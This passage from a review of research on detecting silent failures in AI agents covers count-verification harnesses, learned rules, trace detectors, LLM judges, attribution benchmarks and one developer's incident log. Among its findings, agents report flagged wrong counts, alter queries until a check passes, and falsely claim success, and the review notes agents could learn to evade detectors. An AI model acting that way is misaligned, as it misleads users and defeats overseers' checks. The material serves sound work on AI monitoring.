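Without the results of the extra queries, the judge was almost useless because it had no evidence to distinguish a wrong count from a right one. Blocking the responses it flagged therefore made little difference.

With the evidence, the judge flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault, but the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those runs. In a test with an earlier version of the warning, the agents' average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so the agents had not simply overlooked the problem. Agents seem to treat a number as the expected answer even when they doubt it.

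When the models were told that they could answer "cannot be determined", the share of wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%, though individual models' rates ranged from 0% to 59%. A similar instruction without the count check left 73.3% of answers wrong, so permission to abstain only helps when an agent also has a reason to abstain, such as a warning.

SilentGuard has the harness, rather than the model, decide whether to accept a count. If a count fails the check, the harness sends the query once more. If it fails again, the harness removes the number from the response and accepts only a count that passes. After rejecting two unverified answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined. No model gave more than 4% wrong answers under this rule. When the harness rejected unverified counts but left the failed one visible, wrong answers rose to 8.8%. Some agents then kept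 changing the query until another version passed, and reported that count.

Newer and larger models had the same problem. Across three GPT-5.6 models, which the paper classes as frontier models, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. A plain warning cut wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% in one model but raised them from 59.0% to 63.2% in another. When the researchers told the models to run the count check themselves, 4.5% of answers were wrong, but correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models had become too cautious.

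### Unanswered questions and extra queries

SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. When the API had a fault, SilentGuard returned "cannot be determined" 95.8% of the time, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of 1,000 tasks had a fault, SilentGuard would reduce wrong answers from about 221 to 22 and correct answers from about 678 to 643. The remaining tasks would need another source or a person to answer them.

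The harness could instead try to repair the count by recalculating it a different way. On the original faults, this gave the correct count 57.3% of the time. After finishing the system, Dip and colleagues wrote six new types of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. The repair method returned 49 wrong counts marked as verified. These may be worse than ordinary wrong answers because readers have less reason to question them.

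SilentGuard reduced wrong counts on the new faults from 61.1% to 24.5%. The remaining wrong counts came from faults that kept the sums consistent, as in the tumour-adjacent example. SilentGuard also withheld many correct counts. One fault left 27 of 36 counts correct but disturbed the harness's other queries, so SilentGuard withheld all 36. When the researchers built an API that answered every query from the same false data, the check caught only 2.8% of the wrong counts.

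The researchers examined the documentation of 13 public APIs and found that 61 of 84 operations allow an exact check. They classed all 43 operations that search or list records as checkable, but only five of the 16 that look up a record by its identifier and none of the five that write data. These APIs are unusually well documented, so the share is probably lower for a company's internal tools. Agent A's reading of a PDF doesn't fit the count identity because it extracts a single figure instead of counting records.

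In tests on nine real APIs, agents were asked to count records using documentation in which one filter name had been changed. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% with no guard to 21.3% with SilentGuard, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. A much simpler rule, rejecting any parameter missing from the API's published list, was just as effective by itself, with 21.0% of answers wrong. This rule led to a correct answer more often than withholding a count did, because the agent received an error before the query ran and could often correct the name.

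The parameter list doesn't help if the name is right and the value is wrong. iNaturalist, a database of wildlife observations, ignores dates in the wrong format. When the documentation gave the wrong format, every answer was wrong under the parameter rule alone. SilentGuard also changes a filter's value and checks whether the count changes, since an identical count suggests that the API ignored the filter. This check reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but correct answers reached only 2.9%.

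The checks need no extra model calls, but a run with a fault took an average of 18.9 seconds with SilentGuard and 9.2 seconds without it. Runs with SilentGuard also used almost three times as many tokens, because the agent took more turns. The judge was slower, at 47.2 seconds. Stopping the count check at the first failure reduces the extra queries on a faulty result from 5.2 to 2.3 and catches the same 97.2% of faulty results. A correct result still needs all 5.2 extra queries, which would matter to a company that pays for each query.

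Sending every request twice works better than SilentGuard for brief faults. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with faulty tools, agents completed 60.4% of the tasks with a one-time fault when the harness repeated every call, compared with 47.6% with SilentGuard. But repeating every call also caused 2.36 duplicate payments, bookings or messages per run, compared with 0.24 with SilentGuard.

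### Rules learned from earlier results

Most tools don't come with an exact identity, but software can look for rules that hold across results people believe to be correct. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) call these rules outcome contracts in *Outcome Monitors*. Their software learned 15,041 of them from 400 fault-free workflows in less than two seconds. Such a rule might be that a field is always present, a price is always positive, a start date never comes after an end date, or one number is always a fixed multiple of another.

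A learned rule can be wrong because it reflects only the examples it was learned from. Suppose the software sees four conversions from euros to dollars, all at a rate of 1.10. It could learn that the dollar amount always equals 1.10 times the euro amount, and then raise an alarm when the rate changes to 1.12.

On ToolMaze, the rules flagged 79.6% of faulty results and 1.39% of correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 results were faulty, the rules would flag about 80 of them, along with about 138 correct results. Blocking every flagged result would stop more correct results than faulty ones, so Panthi and Abdelfattah only add a warning to the result. SilentGuard also uses learned rules where it has no exact check, and it withholds a result only if the rule has held on at least 98 examples. None of the learned rules in its ToolMaze runs had that many supporting examples.

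The detection rate fell when the faults came from a different source. Panthi and Abdelfattah planted errors based on the production failures that Wu catalogued. Someone who had not seen the rule types wrote the errors, and the software flagged only about 46% of them. With one model, it caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values, such as numbers and dates, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. The software would do worse on SilentGuard's catalogue, where Dip and colleagues found that learned rules flagged 3.5% of the runs with a fault and 6.2% of those without one. A count of 400, for example, breaks no pattern if earlier queries returned widely varying counts.

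Panthi and Abdelfattah's warnings helped agents much more on ToolMaze than SilentGuard's plain warning did on the catalogue, raising task completion across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. Their warnings also list other tools that can do the same job. The benefit disappeared when they removed this list, and completion rose by 11.4 percentage points when they restored it. An agent that knows only that a result is suspect may have no better result to use. Adding suggestions to the catalogue warnings also helped, but 37.2% of answers were still wrong.

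Runs can also finish successfully with corrupted data. In the test with Wu's types of failure, corrupted values passed into later steps in about a fifth of the runs where researchers could trace them. About two-thirds of those runs still counted as successful. In an online shop benchmark, faults that made a payment differ from its order total had no measured effect on one model's completion rate. It finished 35 of 50 tasks with or without warnings. Many of those tasks didn't depend on the altered total, but an accountant using the same data later would need the total to be correct.

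### Validation rules and reconciliation totals

Data engineers usually write such rules by hand. A validation rule might require every invoice to have a customer number, every currency code to appear on an approved list, or today's table to have roughly as many rows as yesterday's. These rules resemble learned contracts, except that they can include knowledge absent from past data, such as a change in the exchange rate. But they take longer to produce and need updating when the business changes.

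Engineers use reconciliation totals to compare data before and after a transfer. If the ledger contains revenue of €30 million for North and €20 million for South, the loaded table must also contain two rows that add up to €50 million. A workflow that skips South fails both the row count and the sum, but one that swaps the two amounts passes because the errors cancel out, so engineers often compare totals for each subsidiary as well.

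The count identity is a kind of reconciliation total, except that all its numbers come from the same API. That makes it easy to automate, but it can't detect data that is consistently wrong. A total from a separate system can expose the error, provided that the system didn't copy its data from the same place. The separate total can also be out of date, so if the two figures conflict, someone has to decide which is right.

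Detecting agent A's error requires a comparison of this kind. The harness could compare the new revenue figure with last year's figure in the company database and hold back the new one if the two are identical. That would catch the €40 million within seconds, before agent B converts it. Revenue rounded to the nearest million will sometimes be the same two years in a row, so somebody would occasionally have to open the PDF and confirm a correct figure. The rule would also miss a number that A took from the wrong row of the table.

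## Benchmarks of detectors that read agent traces

Somebody had to write a rule about revenue figures to catch agent A's error. A general detector would instead read the full trace of a finished run and need no rules about the task. Researchers test such detectors on two problems. In failure detection, the detector decides whether a run failed. In failure attribution, it is given a run known to have failed and names the step where it went wrong. For the revenue workflow, detection means flagging the run, and attribution means pointing to A's reading of the PDF.

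### Anomalies in the shape of a run

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, trained detectors on runs of two multi-agent systems, a stock-market assistant and a research and writing assistant. They varied the user's question, the system prompt and the language model. The paper reports 894 runs of the writing assistant and 4,275 of the stock assistant, but the second figure is probably a misprint for 4,725. That is the number of combinations of 525 questions, three system prompts and three models, and the normal and anomalous runs add up to the same total.

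The detectors used 16 features of each trace, such as the number of tokens, the time taken, and the number of steps and tool calls. The best detector, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees and learns from labelled examples of normal and anomalous runs. It classified 98.0% of the stock runs and 94.8% of the writing runs correctly. Another method, SVDD, learns only from normal runs by drawing a boundary around them. Its accuracy was 96.5% on the stock runs and 89.6% on the writing runs.

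These accuracies do not show how often the detectors catch wrong answers, because the labels ignore whether the final answer was right. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run as anomalous if it departed from the path an expert expected, used any agent or tool more than once, or contained a recorded error. Features such as the number of tool calls nearly reveal the label. Agents A, B, C and D each run once, in the expected order and without an error, so the revenue run would count as normal and a detector that passed it would be scored as correct.

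XGBoost and SVDD missed the same 13 of the 438 anomalous stock runs in the test. These runs tended to follow short paths with no loops or errors, and Pathak and colleagues consider them strong examples of silent failure. Mazhar and colleagues showed, by planting errors, that corrupted data can leave the shape of a trace almost unchanged.

### Ranking runs by suspicion

Accuracy also depends on the mix of runs. About 62% of the stock runs were anomalous, so a detector that flagged every run would have been about 62% accurate. Researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

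Suppose a detector gives three failed runs scores of 9, 6 and 4, and two successful runs scores of 5 and 2. There are six ways to pair a failed run with a successful one. The failed run scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared several detectors this way. Their benchmark, SILENT-Bench, uses customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and the final state of a database determines whether the agent succeeded. The main detection test used 660 runs by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that succeeded in 64 of them. None of the detectors learned from labelled failures.

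| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's internal activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated tool calls and repeated text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Unusual sequences of tool calls | 0.619 |
| Difference in meaning from successful runs | 0.551 |
| A language model's judgement | 0.433 |

The number of steps predicted failure better than every detector except the one based on activations, but length is not a dependable sign of failure. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, which gave transcript length an AUROC of 0.740, but failed shop runs were slightly shorter, which gave it 0.456. A length limit based on the airline runs would therefore flag the wrong runs in the shop.

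Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The detector reads them just before each of the agent's actions and compares them with the activations from successful runs. The score for step t is

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √d,

where hₜ is the list of d activations, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations in the successful runs. With only two activations, one of them three standard deviations from its mean and the other one, the score would be √((9 + 1)/2), or about 2.2. The highest score of any step becomes the score of the run.

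The result is weaker for failures with no visible sign. When Naagarajan and Streif left out failed runs that contained a tool error, the AUROC fell to 0.624. They also tested FinQA, a set of questions about numbers in financial reports, where a failure is a confident wrong answer, which is closer to agent A's mistake. The activation detector scored between 0.70 and 0.76 across three models, and for one of them transcript length predicted failure just as well.

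Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which companies that use a closed model do not have. The detector also needs a separate set of successful runs for each agent and type of task, for comparison. Somebody has to confirm that those runs succeeded, although the detector's AUROC hardly changed when failures made up 30% of the comparison set.

### Language models as judges

A company without access to activations might use a second model to judge whether the agent succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif tested this with Mistral-Small-24B, which was given each run's whole transcript and labeled 99% of the runs failures. They therefore ranked the runs by the probability the judge assigned to failure, which produced the AUROC of 0.433. The 95% confidence interval is 0.358 to 0.501, so the judge may have been no worse than chance, but it did not help identify failures. It had no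 access to the database, and a successful run can end with the same polite message as a failed one.

That test used one judge and one prompt. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, by Laksh Advani, tested five judges with five prompts on 295 customer-service runs from the tau2-bench benchmark. The judges had to separate real successes from false ones, in which the agent claims to have finished a task but has not. The best AUROC was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. That judge did no better when given the full task specification, scoring 0.632. All five judges are now old, so current models may do better.

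Confident language seems to mislead the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher for runs that ended with words such as "successfully" than for runs in which the agent admitted a problem. Reasoning did not prevent agents from mistaking failure for success either. False successes made up 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's failures, the highest share, and 13% of GPT-5.2's, the lowest. Qwen3-Max-Thinking often reasoned that an action must have worked instead of checking.

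Advani also trained simple classifiers that count words and pairs of words in the transcripts. One of them reached an AUROC of 0.825 on tasks that were not in its training data. This result is somewhat circular, because Advani used phrases in the agent's closing message to label the false successes. But the rest of the transcript also contains signs of failure. In an easier test, where the same tasks could appear in training, a classifier given the transcript without the closing message reached 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one given only the closing message.

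Two of the paper's other comparisons make the judges look worse than they are. According to Advani, if a company reviews the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But the precision figures in the same table imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of them in the top 10% of runs, far below the classifier's 72%.

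In the other comparison, on AppWorld, a classifier had an AUROC of 0.953 and the best judge had 0.537. All of these runs had failed, and the test was to separate runs where the agent falsely claimed success from runs where it admitted failure. A judge that recognised every run as a failure would have no reason to rank one group above the other, so a score near 0.5 is not evidence of bad judgement.

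When Advani trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.67. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, a similar classifier recovered to about 0.8. Agents could also learn to avoid the wording that reveals failure, since rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20% to 25% of cases.

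False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Telecom was the only domain with such a check, and it had only 15 false successes, so other differences between the tasks may explain the gap. The gap is consistent with the SilentGuard experiments, in which a judge became useful as a detector only once it had the results of extra queries.

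### False alarms when failures are rare

A detector with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif set their threshold so that the detector flagged 10% of successful runs. At that setting, a detector that used only activations caught 55.6% of failures, and one that also used text similarity and tool errors caught 63.2%. If a company ran 10,000 workflows a month and 1% failed silently, the combined detector would flag about 63 of the 100 failed runs and 990 of the 9,900 successful ones.

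The share of alerts that are correct is called precision:

precision = cp / (cp + f(1 − p)),

where p is the share of runs that fail, c is the share of failures the detector catches, and f is the share of successful runs it flags. Here the precision is 63/1,053, or 6%. The table shows how it changes with the failure rate.

| Share of runs that fail | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
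| 1% | 63 | 990 | 6% |
| 5% | 316 | 950 | 25% |
| 20% | 1,264 | 800 | 61% |
| 87%, as in the test data | 5,498 | 130 | 98% |

Checking all 1,053 flagged runs would take about 175 hours at ten minutes each, and 37 failures would still go undetected. This is still better than checking at random, since 1,053 random runs would contain only about 11 failures. A stricter threshold that flags 5% of successful runs would give 58 correct alerts and 495 false ones. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should review first.

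By the same calculation, XGBoost's 94.8% accuracy on the writing assistant would come with low precision if anomalies were rare. XGBoost caught 85 of the 86 anomalies in that test and wrongly flagged six of the 49 normal runs. If 1% of 10,000 runs were anomalous, those rates would give 99 correct alerts and about 1,212 false ones. The false-alarm rate is very uncertain, however, because the test included only 49 normal runs.

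George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, measured precision on data in which failures really were rare. Of 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant, 57 contained a wasteful loop, in which the agent kept repeating work without making progress. The researchers tested two signs of such loops:

- Similar text in neighbouring steps caught 52 of the 57, with 267 false alarms. Many of these arose because daily share prices for two companies look alike to a program that compares meanings, even when the numbers differ.
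- Repeated sequences of calls caught 50, with 114 false alarms.

Requiring both signs caught 49 with about 30 false alarms, raising precision to 62%. The two checks often raised false alarms on different runs, so requiring both removed most of them. George and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on these same runs, so precision would probably be lower on new ones.

### Finding the step that went wrong

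Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When in 2025 to test whether software can find the error in a run after an alert. It contains 184 failed runs. Teams of agents assembled by software produced 126 of them, which average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and average about 52 steps. People read each run and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

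The benchmark's first methods used a language model to find this step. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. The best of these methods identified the exact step in 25.4% of the automatically assembled runs and 8.6% of the hand-designed ones.

Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *GraphTracer*, argue that such methods rely too much on the order of events. In their example, an agent retrieves outdated data at step 2. Agents at steps 6, 9 and 13 use the data correctly, and the contradiction appears only when another agent combines the results at step 18. A method that follows the order of events may blame step 18. GraphTracer replaces this order with an information dependency graph and works as follows:

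1. Agents state which earlier results they used. Each result becomes a node, with links to the results that depend on it. If a log contains no such statements, a language model infers the links.
2. The software starts from the wrong final answer and traces backward to everything it depended on.
3. It gives priority to results that many later results use, or that lie on many of the paths to the final answer.
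4. It simulates correcting each candidate. If the run would then have succeeded, the candidate is a root cause.

In the revenue workflow, GraphTracer should point to A's reading of the PDF, because correcting the euro figure would fix the memo. This assumes the memo is already known to be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues used this procedure to label failed runs as training data. They also planted errors in successful runs, mostly in sources that many later steps used. They then trained a model with eight billion parameters to identify the faulty step and the path from it to the final answer. On Who&When, GraphTracer identified the exact step 6 to 8 percentage points more often than its closest competitor, AgenTracer, a model of the same size trained without the graph. The paper's introduction also reports an 18.18% gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its table of Who&When results does not include that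 model.

The eight-point gain on the 58 hand-designed runs amounts to only about five runs. The two models also had different training data, so the graph may not explain the whole gain. The graph's links are only as reliable as the agents' own citations.

### Always naming the last step

Attribution accuracy is hard to interpret without the accuracy of a simple guess for comparison. Naagarajan and Streif tested rules that always name the first, middle or last step without reading the run. On three parts of SILENT-Bench, naming the last step was correct in 67%, 88% and 96% of the failed runs, and no method they tested did better on those parts. On the part where this rule scored 88%, choosing the step with the most unusual activations was correct 53% of the time.

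The rule works because of how the benchmark assigns its labels. Most of these failures are omissions, in which the agent gives up or hands the task to a person too early. No particular action ruined the task, so the benchmark labels the point where the agent gave up, usually the last step. Much of one judge's apparent error came from defining the failure point differently. When Naagarajan and Streif explained the benchmark's convention to it, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% in one part of the benchmark and from 5% to 31% in another.

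They also used replay to look for a step after which failure was certain. After each step of a failed run, the software carried out the correct actions from that point and checked whether the database could still reach the right state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a step after which it could not reach that state. In a separate set of 38 failures with such a step, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time and a random guess 43%. Elsewhere, the share of failures with such a step ranged from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for the telecom tasks in tau2-bench.

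The failures outside the 11.1% may still have had a cause, because replay tests for a point of no return, whereas an investigator usually wants the original mistake. In the revenue workflow, after A misread the table, another agent could still have gone back to the PDF and produced the right memo. Replay would therefore identify a later action that nobody could undo, such as sending the memo, rather than A's mistake.

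The last-step rule is much weaker on Who&When because the decisive steps there are spread more evenly. The table shows how often published systems identified the exact step.

| Method | 58 hand-designed runs | 126 automatically assembled runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the first-, middle- and last-step rules | 12.1% | 15.9% |
| Best original Who&When method | 8.6% | 25.4% |
| CORRECT | 17.2% | 38.1% |
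| AgenTracer | 20.7% | 42.9% |
| RAFFLES | 27.6% | 51.6% |
| GraphTracer | 28.6% | 50.0% |
| CHIEF | 29.3% | 52.0% |
| FAMAS | 41.4% | 23.8% |

Naagarajan and Streif tested whether the systems behind ten published results beat the simple rules by more than chance would explain. CHIEF and RAFFLES passed on the hand-designed runs, while RAFFLES, CORRECT and two versions of AgenTracer passed on the automatically assembled runs. The original Who&When methods failed on both. A rule that always names the second step would be right in about 26% of the automatically assembled runs, slightly more often than the best original method.

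This check did not include GraphTracer or FAMAS. GraphTracer would probably have passed, since its scores are close to those of systems that did. FAMAS repeats the whole task many times and compares the runs. It has the highest score on the hand-designed runs, but it used about 432,000 tokens for each of them, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF.

### What dependency links add

RAFFLES has a model reason repeatedly about possible faults and does not need a dependency graph, yet it performs about as well as GraphTracer and CHIEF. To isolate the effect of a graph's links, researchers need to remove them from a system and leave the rest unchanged.

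*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. A language model reads the log and infers which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps and traces where each problem came from and what it affected. Finally, it uses the links between steps and the text of the steps to choose the decisive error.

One of their examples resembles agent A's mistake. An agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, and a second agent uses it at step 16 to find films that appear in two top-ten lists. The second agent overlooks the film in tenth place and takes the one below it, so the final count at step 19 is five instead of six. The links connect steps 12, 16 and 19. DeFA finds the error at step 16 by comparing the table with what the second agent took from it.

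The full system identified the exact step in 52.7% of the 184 Who&When runs. When Deng and colleagues removed the links between the suspicious steps but kept the steps, accuracy fell 12.5 points to 40.2%, a difference of 23 runs. Part of that drop may come from losing the model's written explanations of how each error spread, which were removed along with the links. With both of the system's graphs removed, accuracy was 36.4%. The full system was right in only 17.2% of the runs with 33 or more steps, which people would find the most tiring to read.

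A graph can also make attribution worse. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIEF and tests a version that gives the model the graph but none of CHIEF's procedures for using it. On the hand-designed runs, the model named the right step more often than with the plain log (19.0% compared with 5.2%), but the right agent less often (37.9% compared with 50.0%). The full system named the right agent 77.6% of the time. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that the dense graph overloaded the model. They also warn that a language model may invent links, and that such errors can carry over into the diagnosis.

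None of these experiments tested provenance recorded by a harness. DeFA and CHIEF infer their links from the log, and so do two other recent methods. *DCFA* (2026) has a model judge whether a later step would have happened without an earlier one, and *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has an agent search the log and build the graph piece by piece. A harness would record only file accesses that happened, but it would link a model's output to everything in its context. A model that reads the log can suggest which of those sources mattered. It isn't clear which kind of graph would help locate more errors.

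*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 380 runs, 220 of which failed. Researchers can run the agents again, and according to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark records the input, output and tool calls for every action. Researchers could use this data to compare how the same attribution system performs with a graph built from the recorded inputs, a graph that a model infers from the text, and only the plain log.

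A similar test for detection would also need successful runs. The detectors in these studies used length, wording, activations or the order of calls, and none received a record of which data each result came from. Such a record might help a detector find a missing subsidiary or an outdated exchange rate, but probably not agent A's error.

The test should also include the false alarms. Who&When contains only failed runs, so it does not test attribution systems on successful ones. If a company sent all 1,053 alerts from the earlier example to a system that always names a faulty step, 990 of its diagnoses would be of successful runs. If the system named the right step for 52.7% of the 63 real failures, about 33 of the 1,053 diagnoses would be correct.

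## Incident records from deployed agent systems

Unlike researchers who build benchmarks, people who run agents every day usually don't know which runs failed. Their incident records are the best evidence of how long failures go unnoticed and who finds them. One of the most detailed comes from Wu, who runs the personal assistant whose new job was never added to the scheduler.

### Twenty-two silent incidents in eight weeks

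The assistant runs on a single Mac and messages its user through WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs collect research papers, analyse notes and monitor the system. By June 2026, the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which compare the system with its developers' written rules.

Between 9 April and 2 June, 22 incidents met Wu's three conditions: the failure reached the live system, all automated indicators stayed normal for some time, and Wu completed a written investigation. Wu excluded crashes that were immediately obvious. In each investigation, Wu traced the failure from its first cause to what the user saw and recorded how long it had stayed silent.

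### An invented platform crisis

Every night, a job called "dream" looks for connections between about 290 notes. A model first extracts noteworthy points, which the job saves in a cache. The model then reads the cache and writes an analysis for the user. One night, the following happened:

1. Text copied from the web contained a malformed character. The program that was preparing a request for the model hit an error partway through, so the request was incomplete.
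2. The server rejected the request with error 400, the web's code for a bad request.
3. The job's logging function wrote the error message to the program's normal output, although programs have a separate channel for errors.
4. The job saved everything in the normal output as the model's answer. The cache filled up with lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
5. The model received these lines as noteworthy points from the notes. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent this to the user as a routine insight. Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models, and the crisis did not exist.

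The system failed even though all the tests passed. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into a believable statement about the world. As in a gray failure, monitoring received no signal of the problem, but here the user also received false information.

Wu made several repairs, including a step that removes malformed characters. The most important was sending the log messages to the error channel with a single redirection operator in the script.

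### Sixty-seven empty checks

The second case concerns the governance checks themselves. Each check is a short program stored in a configuration file, and a checking engine reads it from a particular field and runs it. For 67 checks, the developers had put the program in a field with a different name. The engine found nothing in the expected field and ran an empty program, which raised no error, so it recorded a pass every time.

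Wu discovered the mistake while testing a new check. Before relying on a check, Wu breaks the rule it is supposed to protect and confirms that the check fails, which is fault injection applied to the detector. The new check still passed after Wu broke the rule, and investigating why led Wu to the other empty checks.

The daily audit had been reporting successful checks that had tested nothing. According to Wu, the 67 checks had been empty for months. However, Wu (2026) reports in a blog post from 9 April that the system had only 36 checks, so at least 31 of the 67 were no more than nine weeks old when the study ended on 11 June.

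### Five classes of failure

Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice. An earlier version sorted them by the part of the system that failed, but the same mistakes kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A monitoring script worked on the development computer but crashed on the Mac, and stayed dead for 7 days |
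| Wrong assumption | 4 | A program expected the model's answer to have a fixed number of lines, so a missing line put the wrong text in the title |
| Lost error | 5 | Three programs in a row passed on an error without its cause, leaving the user with only "502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | 4 | The invented platform crisis |
| Omission or faulty diagnosis | 8 | Nobody added a finished job to the scheduler |

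Fabrication is the only class of failure that depends on a language model, though ordinary code produced one case. When the model call failed in a weekly review job, a fallback program assembled leftover headings into something that looked like a review and recorded in the status file that a model had written it. The result passed casual inspection for weeks.

The other two fabrications began with real information in the wrong place. In one, the system saved an alert in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model wrote that it had received a follow-up task and gave instructions for changing the Mac's privacy settings. In the other, a model read a list of recent papers and wrote that the user's project had published a new release. The version number was real but appeared only in the project's internal list of changes.

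### Triggers, amplifiers and concealers

Wu also divides the causes of each incident into a trigger that starts the failure, an amplifier (a design flaw that spreads it), and a concealer that stops people from noticing it. In the platform crisis, the trigger was the malformed character and the amplifier was the logging function that wrote errors into the data. The concealer was probably the lack of tests on the cached text.

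Removing malformed characters would have prevented this incident, but a network fault could later have put another error message in the cache. Moving the log messages to the error channel protects against both. Wu reports that every recurrence followed a repair that addressed only the trigger.

In one case, Wu fixed a script that used a piece of code without loading it first. Two days later, an automated tool made the same mistake in eight other scripts. Wu therefore tries to turn each lesson into a general rule, then a program that searches the whole codebase for violations. No failure covered by one of these programs had recurred by the end of the study, although some programs had been in use for only a few weeks.

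### How long failures lasted and who noticed

Wu reports silent periods of 13 hours to 60 days. The 13-hour failure began when the agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The harness used this name for a control file, and any text in it triggered an instruction to the model to answer with a short code if nothing needed attention. Another program removed the code before sending each message, so the user got no replies.

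The 60-day failure was a backup to an external drive, which macOS was blocking because scheduled jobs did not have permission to access the drive. macOS also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that Wu's software recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding the denials in the operating system's log.

These limits are approximate. Wu knew about the backup failure for at least part of those 60 days, and elsewhere calls the case a 60-day investigation. Detection latency is usually defined as ending when someone first recognises the problem, so in this case it was shorter than 60 days. At the other end of the range, Wu also describes a complete nine-hour outage during which three separate alarms failed.

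People found about 70% of the failures, or roughly 15 of the 22, by reading the assistant's messages or noticing that one was missing. Wu gives no exact count. For two other channels, the results table gives only the words "high" and "rising". Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, with no programming allowed.

A daily job also has a model criticise the previous day's messages. The model found real problems, including a fabrication, but it also reported a complete message as cut off because of an error in how the job sampled the text.

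The near-zero share for unit tests follows from how Wu chose the incidents, because an error that a test catches before it reaches the live system never becomes a silent incident. The tests may have prevented hundreds of failures, but this record can't show how many. It does show that even when a large set of tests passes, a person can still be the main detector of the remaining errors.

### Existing checks and new ones

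Partway through the study, Wu reexamined the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks in place at the time could have caught them.

| Question | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Would the earlier checks have fully prevented it? | 0 of 15 |
| Would they have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Do the checks added afterwards block at least half of the same kind of failure? | 13 of 15 |

Wu's 0% and 87% use different standards, since the first counts only full prevention and the second also counts partial protection. The 13 are also a judgement about future failures, not a count of failures that the new checks stopped.

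In 12 of the 15 incidents, the earlier checks missed the failure because nobody had thought to test that aspect of the system, so more careful work on the existing checks would not have helped. Wu later planted 16 faults in the system, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected gaps. The checks caught all 16, but only after Wu added more in response to the first attempt.

### Would provenance records have helped?

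Wu did not test provenance graphs or receipts on these incidents, so the estimates in the following table are inferences from Wu's descriptions. They assume that the harness records every call, file and message, and that a program applies the rules.

| Class and example | Provenance graph | Receipt | Invariant | Earliest detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment: dead monitoring script | Only with a list of expected runs | Only with a list of expected runs | The script's last report must be recent | First missed run |
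| Wrong assumption: wrong text in the title | No | No | A title must not be a separator line | Before the message goes out |
| Lost error: 67 empty checks | Yes, the checks have no inputs | Yes, the recorded program is empty | Every check must contain code | First audit |
| Fabrication: platform crisis | Yes, the analysis derives from failed calls | Yes, the model calls have no successful result | Cached points must not be error messages | Before the message goes out |
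| Omission: unscheduled job | Only with a list of expected runs | Only with a list of expected runs | Declared jobs must match scheduled jobs | Next daily audit |

The platform crisis is the best case for tracking lineage. Tracing the analysis back through the cache would lead to requests that failed with error 400. A program could follow these links before the message was sent, without needing any information about Hugging Face. The harness would need to store each call's status with its output, because a link to the cache alone would not show that a request had failed.

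A rule that blocked every analysis with a failed call behind it would be too strict. If each of the 290 notes requires one model call and 1% of calls fail, at least one call would fail on about 95% of nights, so the rule would block nearly every analysis. It would be better to keep failed results out of the cache and hold back the analysis only if too many notes are missing.

The graph would help less with the other fabrications. For the false instructions, the alert was in the model's context, so a coarse graph would link it to every later reply in that conversation, including the correct ones. A receipt would work better, since the model's output reported a task that the harness had never given it. Catching the invented release requires comparing it with a list of actual releases. For the weekly review, the lack of a receipt for a successful model call would contradict the status file as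 soon as the job finished.
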